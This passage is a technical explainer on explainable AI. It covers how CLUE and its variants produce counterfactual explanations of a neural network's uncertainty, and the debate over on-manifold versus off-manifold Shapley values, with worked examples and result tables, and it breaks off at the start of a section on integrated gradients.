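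These estimates are imperfect, especially far from the training data. On a toy dataset with two features, the BNN that Antorán and colleagues trained became more uncertain as points moved away from the data vertically, but not in every direction, so it could be confident about a very unusual point. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues for building explanations on such estimates but concedes that methods for producing reliable ones are still at an early stage.

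### How CLUE finds a confident alternative

Antorán and colleagues propose checking the model's uncertainty first. If it is below a threshold, the user explains the prediction with an ordinary attribution method; otherwise, the user explains the uncertainty with CLUE. In their experiments, they set the thresholds so that about 20% of test inputs counted as uncertain.

CLUE needs a differentiable estimate of uncertainty and a VAE trained on similar data. Instead of changing pixels or table entries directly, it changes the VAE's code z, which the decoder μ turns into an input. CLUE looks for the code that minimises

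$$L(z) = H\bigl(y \mid \mu(z)\bigr) + \lambda_x \lVert \mu(z) - x_0 \rVert_1$$

The left-hand term is the model's uncertainty about the decoded input. The right-hand term is the total absolute difference from the original input x₀, multiplied by a weight λ_x. An optional third term penalises changes to the prediction, but the main experiments leave it out. The search runs like this:

1. Encode the original input, and use the average code that the encoder gives for it as the starting point.
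2. Decode the current code into an input.
3. Run the model on that input and compute its uncertainty.
4. Add the distance cost.
5. Adjust the code with one step of Adam, at a learning rate of 0.1.
6. Repeat from step 2 for at least 3 and at most 35 steps. Stop early if the loss falls by less than 1% of its starting value in three consecutive steps.
7. Decode the final code and compare the result with the original.

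Suppose a digit gets an even split between 4 and 9, with an entropy of 0.693, and the VAE reproduces it exactly, so the distance penalty is 0. Closing the gap at the top changes the split to 95 to 5 in favour of 9. The entropy falls to 0.199 and the distance penalty rises to 0.24. Their total of 0.439 is lower than 0.693, so CLUE selects the changed digit over the original. Redrawing the digit more thoroughly might give a split of 99 to 1, with an entropy of 0.056, but if the distance penalty were 0.45, the total would be 0.506 and CLUE would still select the smaller change.

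The stopping rule can end the search while the model is still uncertain, so the result needs checking against the threshold (an entropy of 0.5 for digits). Antorán and colleagues report rare failures, which they attribute to bad starting points.

The starting point matters most for complex data. On digits, starting from the encoder's code reduced uncertainty about as much as starting from a code of all zeros, but changed the image less. On three of the four tabular datasets, the choice of starting point made no visible difference.

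An image display multiplies each pixel's change by its own absolute value, so a change of −0.9 becomes −0.81 and one of 0.1 becomes 0.01. The sign shows whether CLUE added or removed ink, and the squaring makes the small errors that any VAE produces less visible. For tables, the display highlights every change of category, but it highlights a number only if it moved by at least 15 percentile points relative to the training data.

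CLUE can suggest adding a stroke to an image, whereas LIME can only score parts already in it. CLUE also doesn't need the user to choose a class to explain, which is convenient when several classes are about equally likely.

### CLUE against a version of FIDO

To test whether the changes address real causes of uncertainty, Antorán and colleagues needed data whose true uncertainty they knew. They trained a VAE on a real dataset, including its labels, and treated this model as the ground truth. They used it to generate artificial data, then trained the BNN and CLUE's own VAE on those data. They could then use the ground-truth model to compute how ambiguous an input really was before and after a change. Epistemic uncertainty depends on the BNN, so they tested whether a change reduced it by measuring how much closer the BNN's predictions came to the ground-truth labels.

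"Getting a CLUE" compares CLUE with two baselines. The first takes a single step in the direction that lowers the uncertainty fastest. The second, U-FIDO, adapts FIDO's mask search to minimise uncertainty instead of maximising a class score. It keeps some features and replaces the rest with their average under a conditional VAE. The printed loss reverses the penalty, as the FIDO paper's does, which would favour changing more features. But U-FIDO changed the inputs less than CLUE did, so the code was probably correct.

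Each method has a setting that trades a larger drop in uncertainty against a larger change to the input. This table scores the best compromise for each, from 0 (ideal) to 1 (worst):

| Data (number of features) | Uncertainty | Gradient step | CLUE | U-FIDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law students' grades (4) | epistemic | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| | aleatoric | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Reoffending (7) | epistemic | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
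| | aleatoric | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Wine quality (11) | epistemic | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| | aleatoric | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Credit default (23) | epistemic | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| | aleatoric | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| MNIST digits (784) | epistemic | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| | aleatoric | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

CLUE and U-FIDO each perform best in four of the ten comparisons. U-FIDO does best on the smallest table and CLUE on the images. Antorán and colleagues suggest that U-FIDO's random masks become too noisy when there are many features, while CLUE searches over a short code.

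CLUE does better when the score measures realism instead of the size of the change. The paper reports that CLUE was best in eight of ten tasks, but the printed figures show six wins and a tie.

These tests evaluate the explanations with a VAE, which could favour methods that use one, but the results on real digits were similar. CLUE lowered the entropy by 0.628 on average and U-FIDO by 0.409. The gradient step lowered it by 0.601, but its images were much further from the nearest training image, because it mostly added noise that made the BNN confident. On the reoffending data, CLUE lowered the entropy by only 0.014 on average, so there was little it could explain.

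### Can people use these explanations?

Antorán and colleagues also tested whether CLUE helps people predict when a model will be unsure. Forty graduate students in machine learning took part, ten for each of four ways of choosing an example. Each question showed an input on which the model was uncertain and one on which it was confident, then asked whether it would be confident on a third. There were 18 questions, half about law students' grades and half about reoffending. Only the source of the confident example differed between groups:

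| Source of the confident example | All questions | Model confident | Model uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLUE | 82.2% | 71.0% | 96.3% |
| Another person's choice | 62.2% | 38.0% | 92.5% |
| Random test input | 61.7% | 31.0% | 100% |
| Gradient step | 52.8% | 20.9% | 92.5% |

Nearly all of CLUE's advantage came from inputs the model was confident about. The other groups seem to have answered "uncertain" most of the time, which guarantees a good score in the last column. CLUE's examples apparently helped people see what would make the model confident.

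In a smaller study, the researchers created the cause of uncertainty themselves. From the training digits, they removed forty sevens with a dash through the stem and the twelve sevens most similar to each, 520 in total. They did the same with fours that have a closed, triangular top. The BNN was then unsure about dashed sevens and closed fours in the test set. Five students who saw only examples labelled "certain" or "uncertain" predicted the model's uncertainty correctly 67% of the time. Five who also saw CLUE's changes were correct 88% of the time. The groups were tiny, but this test is more convincing than the one on tabular data because the cause of the uncertainty was known.

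### Several explanations, and faster ones

An uncertain input can have several good explanations, but CLUE finds only one per run. Antorán and colleagues found others by adding a little random noise to the starting code and running the search again. One example from the reoffending data was a woman over 45 with a felony charge and one earlier conviction. The model became confident if the charge was a misdemeanour and she had no earlier conviction, or if she was instead a man aged 25 to 45. Both changes help explain the model's behaviour, but she could not act on either.

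This gives no control over how far the search moves from the original code, so it can reach a confident example of any class, which explains nothing about the original input. *δ-CLUE* (Ley, Bhatt and Weller, 2021) therefore limits the search to codes within a distance δ of the original. It starts from many points inside that limit and moves any code that steps outside back to the boundary. A larger δ allows lower uncertainty but also larger changes. With a suitable δ, the results can show that a 7 the model is unsure about is close to both a clear 7 and a clear 9.

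Many of these results are near-duplicates. The same researchers' ∇-CLUE searches for a set of explanations together and rewards differences between them (Ley, Bhatt and Weller, *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates*, 2021). The loss for k explanations is

$$L(z_1,\dots,z_k) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} L(z_i) - \lambda_D D(z_1,\dots,z_k)$$

D measures diversity, and λ_D sets its weight. One choice for D is the determinant of a matrix whose entries are 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance between two explanations. For a pair of explanations, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + d)². It is 0 if they are identical, 0.75 at a distance of 1 and 0.94 at a distance of 3, so further increases in distance add less and less to D. In tests with sets of ten explanations, diversity rose considerably and average uncertainty only slightly.

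Instead of searching for each input, GLAM-CLUE, from the same paper, learns one fixed shift in the code for a whole group of inputs, such as from uncertain 4s to confident 4s, and applies it to each new input. After 17.6 seconds of training, it took 0.024 seconds per digit on a CPU, about 200 times faster than CLUE's 4.68 seconds. The model classified 98% of the shifted 4s as 4, compared with 87% of CLUE's results.

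Someone has to choose the group before applying the shift, but the class of an uncertain input is in doubt. Ley and colleagues suggest trying several classes and keeping the best result. A fixed shift is also the same for every uncertain 4, whether the problem is a gap at the top or a smudge at the bottom. It therefore summarises what tends to make 4s uncertain but is less suited to explaining a particular one.

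### Does CLUE return the nearest realistic input?

For an out-of-distribution input, CLUE returns at best a nearby realistic input on which the model is confident. Antorán and colleagues make the stronger claim that it returns the nearest in-distribution analogue, and they illustrate this with a digit whose lower part CLUE repairs. The loss doesn't guarantee the nearest analogue, because it rewards only confidence and closeness, and realism comes only from the decoder. The search is also local, and it starts from a code produced by an encoder that may not have been trained on anything like the input.

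A bigger problem arises if the VAE can't represent the input. Antorán and colleagues tested VAEs of different sizes and found that small VAEs reconstructed uncertain digits as more ordinary ones, which removed much of the uncertainty before the search began. The resulting explanations highlighted whatever the VAE had failed to reproduce. Ley and colleagues likewise found that shorter codes gave blurrier images, and that the model was less uncertain about them.

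This is easy to check by running the model on the plain reconstruction. If the original has an entropy of 0.9, the reconstruction 0.3 and CLUE's final image 0.2, then 0.6 of the total drop of 0.7 came from the VAE's redrawing and only 0.1 from the search. The redrawing may still have removed the feature that caused the uncertainty, but it may also have removed harmless details.

Pohland and Tomlin (2025) provide a useful test in *Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals* because they knew why the model lacked confidence. They used simulated pictures of the moon's surface and photographs of German speed-limit signs, with 600 low-confidence images from each. The causes were unfamiliar content, noise, coarse pixels, and changes in brightness, contrast or colour saturation. One of their methods, which closely resembles CLUE, searches an autoencoder's codes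 for a nearby image that the model classifies with high confidence.

The search produced a confident image for 98% of the moon pictures and all of the sign photographs. But plain reconstruction without the search succeeded for 89% of the moon pictures and 75% of the sign photographs. The confidence measure partly depends on how well the same autoencoder reproduces an image, so the autoencoder's own outputs have an advantage. The images were more realistic than the originals and often lacked the problem that the originals had. Noise disappeared, overexposed pictures became darker, and astronauts were removed from the moon pictures.

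The speed-limit signs show why a confident result can mislead. The classifier was trained on signs for seven limits from 30 to 120 km/h, but not on 20 km/h signs. The autoencoder replaced the 2 with a digit from a familiar limit. The result is close to the nearest familiar input, which is what CLUE is designed to find, and the change correctly identifies the 2 as the problem. But the new sign shows the wrong limit, and anyone who took it as a correction would think the car could go faster.

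Pohland and Tomlin also asked a language model, LLaMA 3.2 with 11 billion parameters, to name the cause of low confidence. For unfamiliar objects on the moon, its accuracy rose from 8% with the original picture alone to 25% with the counterfactual from the search. For the 20 km/h signs, its accuracy fell from 2% to 0%. The model is small by current standards, so a stronger one might well do better. After further training on examples with correct explanations, LLaMA got 99% right in both cases from the original pictures alone. Pohland and Tomlin did not test whether people could identify the causes.

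### Attributing the uncertainty, or withholding the explanation

According to *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026), most newer work differs from CLUE by applying ordinary attribution methods to the uncertainty instead of the class score. For aleatoric uncertainty, one can add an output that predicts the variance and compute an attribution map for it. Another method makes a map for each network in an ensemble and uses the covariance between the maps to explain the uncertainty of the combined prediction. Shapley values, which divide credit between features, can similarly explain an outlier detector's score.

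Such methods can run into the problem FIDO was designed to solve. Replacing a feature with a fixed value may make the input less familiar, and epistemic uncertainty is supposed to rise on unfamiliar inputs. A feature could then appear to have kept uncertainty down only because its replacement was unfamiliar. One of the methods described in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* uses fixed-value replacements in its evaluation. Generative fills would be a natural remedy, and U-FIDO already uses them.

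*Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) proposes withholding both attribution maps and counterfactuals when epistemic uncertainty is high, and telling the user only that the model lacks relevant training. For one sample in a glass dataset, an attribution method ranked barium content and refractive index as the most important features. On a plot of those two features, the sample lay far from the training data, so there was little reason to trust the explanation.

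This policy is sensible for the chest X-ray, because even finding the nearest everyday photograph would not help a doctor. It is too cautious for a seven with a dash, where CLUE can show that the dash makes the model uncertain. Whether to follow it should depend on how far the input is from the training data, which a BNN's uncertainty alone may not measure reliably.

A separate detector could flag unfamiliar inputs before they are explained. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance* (Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio, 2025) describes one that measures how far an input is from a counterfactual across the classifier's decision boundary. The same counterfactual helps to interpret the detector's result. On ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the detector ranked an unfamiliar image as more unusual than a familiar one 92.55% of the time. With a threshold that accepts 95%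 of familiar images, it still accepts 33.55% of unfamiliar ones, which would then receive an ordinary attribution map.

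## Shapley values on realistic inputs, and credit for unused features

Shapley values, the most widely used explanation scores for tables, divide a model's prediction among its features. Measuring how much an applicant's income contributed to a loan decision requires running the model without the income. Most models can't run with a missing value, so the gap has to be filled, as it does when part of a photograph is hidden. Plausible values keep the input realistic, but they can also give credit to a feature the model never uses. Researchers disagree about whether that is a mistake.

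### Dividing a prediction between features

Lloyd Shapley devised his rule in 1953 to divide a team's earnings among its members. For a prediction, the members are the features. They join one at a time in random order, and each gets credit for the change in the model's output when it joins. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

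Here N is the set of all n features, and S is the set of features added before feature i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those features come before i. The value function v(S) stands for the model's output given only the features in S.

This is the only rule that meets the four conditions Olsen and Christensen (2026) list in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*. The credits add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one. Features that always contribute equally get equal credit, and a feature that never changes v gets none. If v is a weighted sum of other value functions, the credits are the same weighted sum of the credits for those functions.

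All four conditions concern v, and somebody has to choose v. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, compare two choices:

$$v_{\text{off}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{p(x')}\bigl[f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{on}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{p(x' \mid x_S)}\bigl[f(x')\bigr]$$

where f is the model, x_S holds the known features, and S̄ is the set of missing ones. The off-manifold version copies the missing values from a randomly chosen row of the data, whatever the known values are. The on-manifold version draws them given the known values, which is the same averaging that defined a prediction with a region unseen. Many papers call the first version marginal or interventional and the second conditional or observational. As Sarpong and Commey note, the two agree only when the features are independent.

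Features are rarely independent. In census data, for example, copying cells between rows can produce a husband who has never married (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019, *Asymmetric Shapley values*). SHAP, the most popular software for Shapley values, mostly works by copying cells in this way. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, defined missing features by the on-manifold formula but computed the off-manifold one, as an approximation that assumes the features are independent.

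A very small example shows how much the choice matters. Two features are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and they always match. The model returns x₁ and ignores x₂. For the input (1, 1), the value functions are:

| Known features | Off-manifold | On-manifold |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Off the manifold, x₁ adds 0.5 whether it joins first or second, and x₂ never adds anything, so the Shapley values are 0.5 and 0. On the manifold, knowing x₂ reveals x₁. Whichever feature joins first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 0.25.

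### Estimating the on-manifold value

Splicing rows takes almost no effort, but the on-manifold value requires an estimate for every set of known features, and a table with 14 columns has 16,384 such sets. Frye and colleagues developed two ways to get these estimates.

The first uses a generative model of the missing features. It is a variational autoencoder with an extra encoder that sees only the known features, with −1 written in place of the others. During training, this masked encoder learns to predict the codes that the ordinary encoder gives for the complete row. Estimating v_on(S) then takes five steps:

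1. Replace the features outside S with −1.
2. Draw a code from the masked encoder.
3. Decode it into a complete row.
4. Run the model on that row.
5. Repeat from step 2 and average the outputs.

The second way skips the rows altogether. It trains a network g to predict the model's output directly from a partial row, by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\,\bigl|f(x) - g(x_S)\bigr|^2$$

The training targets are the model's own outputs, so training needs no labels. When the known features leave several outputs possible, the single guess with the lowest expected squared error is their mean. A perfectly trained g would therefore return v_on(S).

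The generative model is more flexible, because it works for any number of models trained on the same data, and the user can inspect the rows it fills in. The direct network has to be trained again for each model, but it needed about a tenth as many model runs for the same precision. It was also more accurate. This table gives the mean squared difference between the model's output on a complete row and the estimate from a partial one, with the standard deviation over ten training runs:

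| Data | Splicing | Generative model | Direct network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 ± 0.0007 | 0.0441 ± 0.0002 |
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 ± 0.0009 | 0.0200 ± 0.0001 |
| Census | 0.0344 | 0.0300 ± 0.0006 | 0.0250 ± 0.0001 |
| MNIST digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 ± 0.0005 | 0.0121 ± 0.0001 |

The error cannot reach zero, because a partial row doesn't fully determine the prediction. The drug-use data have only ten yes-or-no features, so Frye and colleagues could calculate the lowest possible error, 0.0436, by counting matching rows. The generative model closed about half of the gap between splicing's error and that minimum, and the direct network closed 97%.

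Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) criticise both estimators in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*. The generative model decodes a whole new row, so it may change the values of the known features. FIDO avoids this by putting the visible pixels back. The direct network, if flexible enough to fit its training data perfectly, learns the average output over training rows that match the known values exactly. With continuous measurements, usually only one row matches, so a single known feature already gives the full prediction. The first feature added therefore gets all the credit, and averaged over all orders, every feature gets the same amount.

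That would be a useless explanation, but the network in Frye and colleagues' tests can't have been close to memorising, because they chose its settings on held-out rows and measured the errors on test rows, where memorisation would have done badly. The warning matters more for small tables, or for anyone who trains the network without such a check.

Olsen and Christensen compared many more estimators, extending *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023). Their newest candidate is TabPFN, a network pre-trained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. It reads a table as context and makes predictions without further training, so one can use it to predict the model's output separately for each set of known features. The error measure is similar to Frye and colleagues', and scores are comparable only within a column:

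| Estimator | Abalone (7 features) | Diabetes (10) | Wine (11) | Adult census (14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splicing | 8.679 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| Variational autoencoder | 1.182 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
| Random forests, one per set | 1.239 | 0.143 | 0.071 | 0.027 |
| TabPFN, best version | 1.135 | 0.125 | 0.129 | 0.029 |

Splicing does so badly on the abalone data because the measurements are lengths and weights with an average correlation of 0.89. On the diabetes data, a plain multivariate normal distribution scored 0.127, slightly better than the autoencoder, so a generative network isn't always worth using.

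Olsen and Christensen describe TabPFN as only marginally worse than the best method when it isn't the best itself. This is true on the Adult data but not on the wine data, where its error is nearly twice that of the random forests and not far below that of splicing. They recommend an estimator that resembles the model being explained, which for the wine data was a random forest, whose output changes in jumps. TabPFN's great advantage is speed. On a version of the abalone data with one more feature, it took about 4 minutes on a graphics card, while the autoencoder took roughly 12 hours on an ordinary processor.

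The autoencoder also has a practical advantage, because a single one covers every set of known features. According to the software paper *shapr* (2025), an alternative based on conditional trees needs 2^M − 2 models for M features, which is 16,382 for the Adult data.

### Where splicing gives wrong answers

A lower error shows that an estimator is closer to v_on, but not that v_on gives better explanations. Frye and colleagues tested whether it does, using artificial data for which they knew the right explanation.

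Frye and colleagues generated 10,000 rows of 20 features. A hidden coin toss determined whether a row's features clustered around 0 or around 1. In the 1% of rows that were outliers, the first five features clustered around the opposite value from the other fifteen. An isolation forest, a standard outlier detector, found all the outliers. These rows were outliers because their first five features differed from the rest, so the researchers counted an explanation as wrong unless those five had the largest Shapley values.

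Off-manifold explanations were wrong for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest, while on-manifold explanations were wrong far less often. Splicing fails here because it creates outliers itself. If the known features cluster around 1 and the missing ones come from a row that clusters around 0, the detector flags the combined input as an outlier even when none of the first five features is known.

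The on-manifold values in this test came from the exact formula that generated the data, including the outliers. In practice nobody has that formula, and a generative model has to learn it from data with few or no outliers.

*Generative Inpainting for Shapley-Value-Based Anomaly Explanation* (Tritscher et al., 2024) uses a diffusion model to supply the missing values in SHAP for real anomaly detection. The model was trained on tables of computer network traffic and of business transactions, the latter for detecting fraud by employees. The research group's code, *XAI-diffusion* (LSX-UniWue), fills in the values with RePaint, an image inpainting procedure that keeps restoring the known values while the diffusion model removes noise from the rest. The paper reports consistently strong explanations across several detectors. This is encouraging because the inputs to be explained were themselves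 unusual, but the evidence comes from only two datasets.

In their other main test, Frye and colleagues used a neural network that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They compared it with a version altered to suppress its dependence on sex. The two networks were equally accurate and made the same prediction for 98.5% of people. The off-manifold Shapley value for sex fell to zero in the altered network, while the on-manifold values of the two networks stayed similar.

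The zero is correct in the sense that the second network barely responds to the column for sex. But its predictions hardly changed, so it presumably gets much the same information from other columns, such as the one that records whether someone is a husband. An auditor who relied on off-manifold values would conclude that sex no longer played any part. On-manifold values would show that it still did, but not whether the network used the column itself or a substitute.

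Frye and colleagues also trained 1,024 separate random forests on the drug-use data, one for every subset of the ten features, and calculated how much accuracy each feature added on average. The results matched the on-manifold values of a single forest trained on all ten. For a good model, then, on-manifold values measure how informative each feature is about the label. That is useful to know, but one could learn it without studying how this particular model works.

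### Information or use?

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) consider on-manifold values a mistake. In the example with x₁ and x₂, which is theirs, the model ignores x₂, yet x₂ gets a credit of 0.25. This is consistent with the condition that a feature which never changes anything gets no credit, because the condition applies to v, and x₂ changes v_on. But people who want an explanation care about the model f, whose output x₂ never changes.

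Their deeper argument is that a program's inputs cause its output, whatever causes what in the outside world. To find the effect of an input, one should therefore set it to a value and leave the other inputs with their usual distribution. Setting x₂ to 1 inside the program doesn't change x₁, even though observing that x₂ is 1 tells us something about x₁. On this view, the SHAP software was already computing the right quantity, and its independence assumption was wrongly treated as an approximation.

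Janzing and colleagues support this with experiments on linear models, where off-manifold values came closer to the true contributions. But they define a feature's true contribution as its coefficient times its distance from the mean, which is the off-manifold Shapley value for a linear model, so the experiments add little to the argument.

Linear models also hide the main weakness of the causal view, which is that it relies on what the model does with inputs that never occur. In the two-feature example, the data contain only (0, 0) and (1, 1), so training can't distinguish between the following models. Each returns 0 for the first input and 1 for the second:

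| Model | Off-manifold values at (1, 1) | On-manifold values at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| x₂ | 0 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| 11x₁ − 10x₂ | 5.5 and −5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

Frye and colleagues see this as an argument for on-manifold values, since models that behave identically on all real data get identical explanations. Janzing and colleagues could reply that the models are different programs and should get different explanations. Both are right about the table. The last row is an important warning if someone might feed the model a mismatched pair, but if nobody ever will, the 5.5 and −5 describe behaviour that has no consequences.

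Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, conclude that the choice between on-manifold and off-manifold Shapley values depends on the application. Their example of a case that favors off-manifold values is a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and set them to their averages one at a time, in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the off-manifold ranking, because the on-manifold ranking placed some features that the model hardly used near the top.

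Chen and colleagues illustrate the use of on-manifold values with a leukaemia example. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. A sparse linear model tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the others, even if the one it uses is the wrong one. On-manifold values spread the credit over the group, and ranking genes by them recovered more of the 40, which would help a researcher choose genes for the next experiment. Chen and colleagues also point out that training with a different penalty spreads the model's weights over correlated genes, so that off-manifold values reflect the correlations better too.

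The loan test somewhat favours off-manifold values by design, since it changes one input and holds the rest fixed. A real applicant who gets a better-paid job will probably see several other entries change as well. The distinction is still sensible, and it helps explain the 0.25 for x₂, which measures how much x₂ reveals about the prediction, not how much the model used it.

On-manifold credit can also go to features the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they added body mass index to the features to be explained, it received credit although it wasn't an input to the model, and the other features received less. The explanation of a fixed model can therefore depend on which unused features are in the data.

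*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) reports both kinds of credit by splitting each on-manifold value into a direct effect and an effect through dependent features. For x₂, the whole 0.25 would be indirect. *Asymmetric Shapley values* instead counts only the orders in which known causes join before their effects. If x₁ causes x₂, then x₁ always joins first and gets the full 0.5. If x₂ causes x₁, then x₂ gets the full 0.5 even though the model doesn't use it, which conflicts with Janzing and colleagues' view. In census data, this rule gave sex the largest value because sex comes before marital status and occupation in the causal order.

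Neither version guarantees a stable ranking. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that equally good models can rank correlated features with equal causal effects in different orders, even with on-manifold values. When two values are as close as 0.25 and 0.25, small chance differences in training can decide which feature ranks higher.

It is also unclear whether the choice improves decisions. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) showed eight versions of Shapley values to 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, over 3,735 case reviews. No version reliably made them more accurate. When they saw conditional values, their odds of reporting higher confidence were 1.58 times what they were with no explanation, but their odds of being right were almost the same (0.99 times). That extra confidence is worrying, though a better estimator might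 do better. The study estimated conditional values by giving more weight to similar rows, and left out generative models as too slow for this kind of work.

### Keeping only the realistic splices

To respect both the model and the data, Yeh and colleagues use a value function that multiplies the model's output on a spliced input by the probability density of that input, so unrealistic splices count for little. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, object that this explains the product of the model and the density, which can be quite different from the model. In their example, the two features are independent and normally distributed, and the model is exp(x₁²/2). The density contains a factor exp(−x₁²/2), which cancels the model, so the product depends only on x₂. As a result, x₁ gets zero credit for every input, although it is the only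 feature the model uses.

Their own method, ManifoldShap, uses the density only to decide which inputs to keep:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\; X \in Z\bigr]$$

The *do* marks an intervention, as in Janzing and colleagues' argument, and Z is the set of inputs treated as realistic, for example those with a density above some threshold. Under their assumptions, it can be computed by splicing rows as usual, discarding every splice outside Z, and averaging the model's output over the rest. A low threshold gives nearly the off-manifold values, while raising it makes the explanation less sensitive to the model's odd behaviour on unrealistic inputs but also less accurate about what the model uses.

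Taufiq and colleagues tested this with two features that had a correlation of 0.85 and a model that returned x₁. The on-manifold value was larger for the unused x₂ than for x₁ on more than 30% of 500 random inputs. This happened on 4% of the inputs with ManifoldShap and on none with off-manifold values.

One can check the first figure by hand. With normally distributed features, the on-manifold values are

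$$\phi_1 = x_1 - 0.425\,x_2, \qquad \phi_2 = 0.425\,x_2$$

For x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 1, the Shapley values are 0.075 and 0.425, so x₂, which the model ignores, gets more than five times the credit of x₁, which it uses. This happens because the expected prediction given x₂ alone is 0.85, and adding x₁ lowers it to 0.5. x₂ ranks above x₁ whenever x₁ lies between 0 and 0.85x₂, which happens for 32% of inputs. At a correlation of 0.5, it would still happen for 17%.

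Taufiq and colleagues then changed the model only on unrealistic inputs, which left its test error at zero. After this change, x₂ ranked first for more than half of the inputs with off-manifold Shapley values, and for about 10% with ManifoldShap.

They also built classifiers for criminal records and for crime statistics that relied on race alone for realistic inputs and on unrelated columns for all others. ManifoldShap ranked race as the top feature for most inputs and never ranked an unrelated column first. Off-manifold and on-manifold values both ranked unrelated columns first more often than race. However, the comparison favoured ManifoldShap, which used the same boundary between realistic and unrealistic inputs that the classifiers used to switch their behaviour. An auditor wouldn't know that boundary. They also deliberately correlated the unrelated columns with race to expose the weakness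 of on-manifold values.

ManifoldShap is a reasonable compromise when features are loosely related, but it doesn't settle the original dispute, because no method that uses only realistic inputs can separate two features that never differ in those inputs. In the example where x₁ and x₂ always match, ManifoldShap discards every splice that combines a 0 with a 1. Knowing x₂ then reveals x₁ again, so the unused feature again receives a credit of 0.25.

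### Unused regions in FIDO's maps

FIDO also samples the hidden part of an input given the visible part, so its maps can credit a region that the classifier ignores. Suppose two regions of an image always match and the classifier looks only at the left one. If FIDO hides the left region and keeps the right, a good inpainter can restore the left from the right, and the class score stays high. As with the photograph of two dogs, keeping either region is enough under the preservation objective. But here the classifier ignores the right region, and a map that marks only that region has the same lowest loss as a map that marks only the left. Shapley values would instead split the credit between the two regions.

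Under the deletion objective, replacing the left region alone does not lower the score, because the inpainter restores it by copying the right region. The score falls only if FIDO replaces both regions, so the best map marks both.

Whether the search finds these maps depends on how the program computes gradients. If it treats each fill as fixed, the right region has no effect on the score, and the penalty alone pushes its probability of being kept towards 0. Keeping the left region still raises the score whenever the right one is hidden, so a preservation map should end up keeping the left region. If the gradient also passes through the inpainter, the right region gets credit for helping to restore the left.

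Real photographs seldom contain perfect copies, but partial ones are common, and the net around the tench may have been one. Replacing only the suspect region, such as the net, would test whether the classifier uses it. Crude fills such as grey or noise are good enough for this test, because no fill can change the score unless the classifier uses the region.

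## Gradient paths drawn by a generative model, and whether they help

Integrated gradients (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) brings in all the features together, a little at a time, whereas Shapley values bring them in one by one. It fades a photograph in from a reference image, usually a black one, and adds up how strongly the classifier responds to each pixel along the way. But a half-faded photograph can be as unfamiliar to the classifier as one with a grey patch, so several groups have replaced the fade with a series of images from a generative model. Kavak and Wachinger (2026) examined these methods in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* and found that most of the improvement comes from replacing the black starting image, which doesn't require a generative model.

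### From a black image to the photograph

Call the photograph x, the reference image x′ and the classifier's score for the class f. The score of pixel i is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + t(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

As t goes from 0 to 1, the image changes from the reference to the photograph. The gradient inside the integral is the rate at which f changes as pixel i gets brighter. Integrated gradients averages this rate from t = 0 to t = 1 and multiplies it by the pixel's total change in brightness.

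The pixel scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. If the class score is 9 for the photograph and 1 for the black image, the pixel scores add up to 8.

The factor x_i − x′_i in front of the integral causes a problem for dark objects when the reference is black. A black pixel in the photograph matches the reference, so the factor is 0 and the pixel gets no credit. In Kavak and Wachinger's examples, this spoils the map for a dark ski mask. A white reference would cause the same problem for snow, as a grey patch does when it covers a grey wall.

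### Why the path matters

The fade is only one way to get from the reference to the photograph. For any smooth path γ(t) between them, the score of pixel i becomes

$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\gamma(t))}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{d\gamma_i(t)}{dt}\,dt$$

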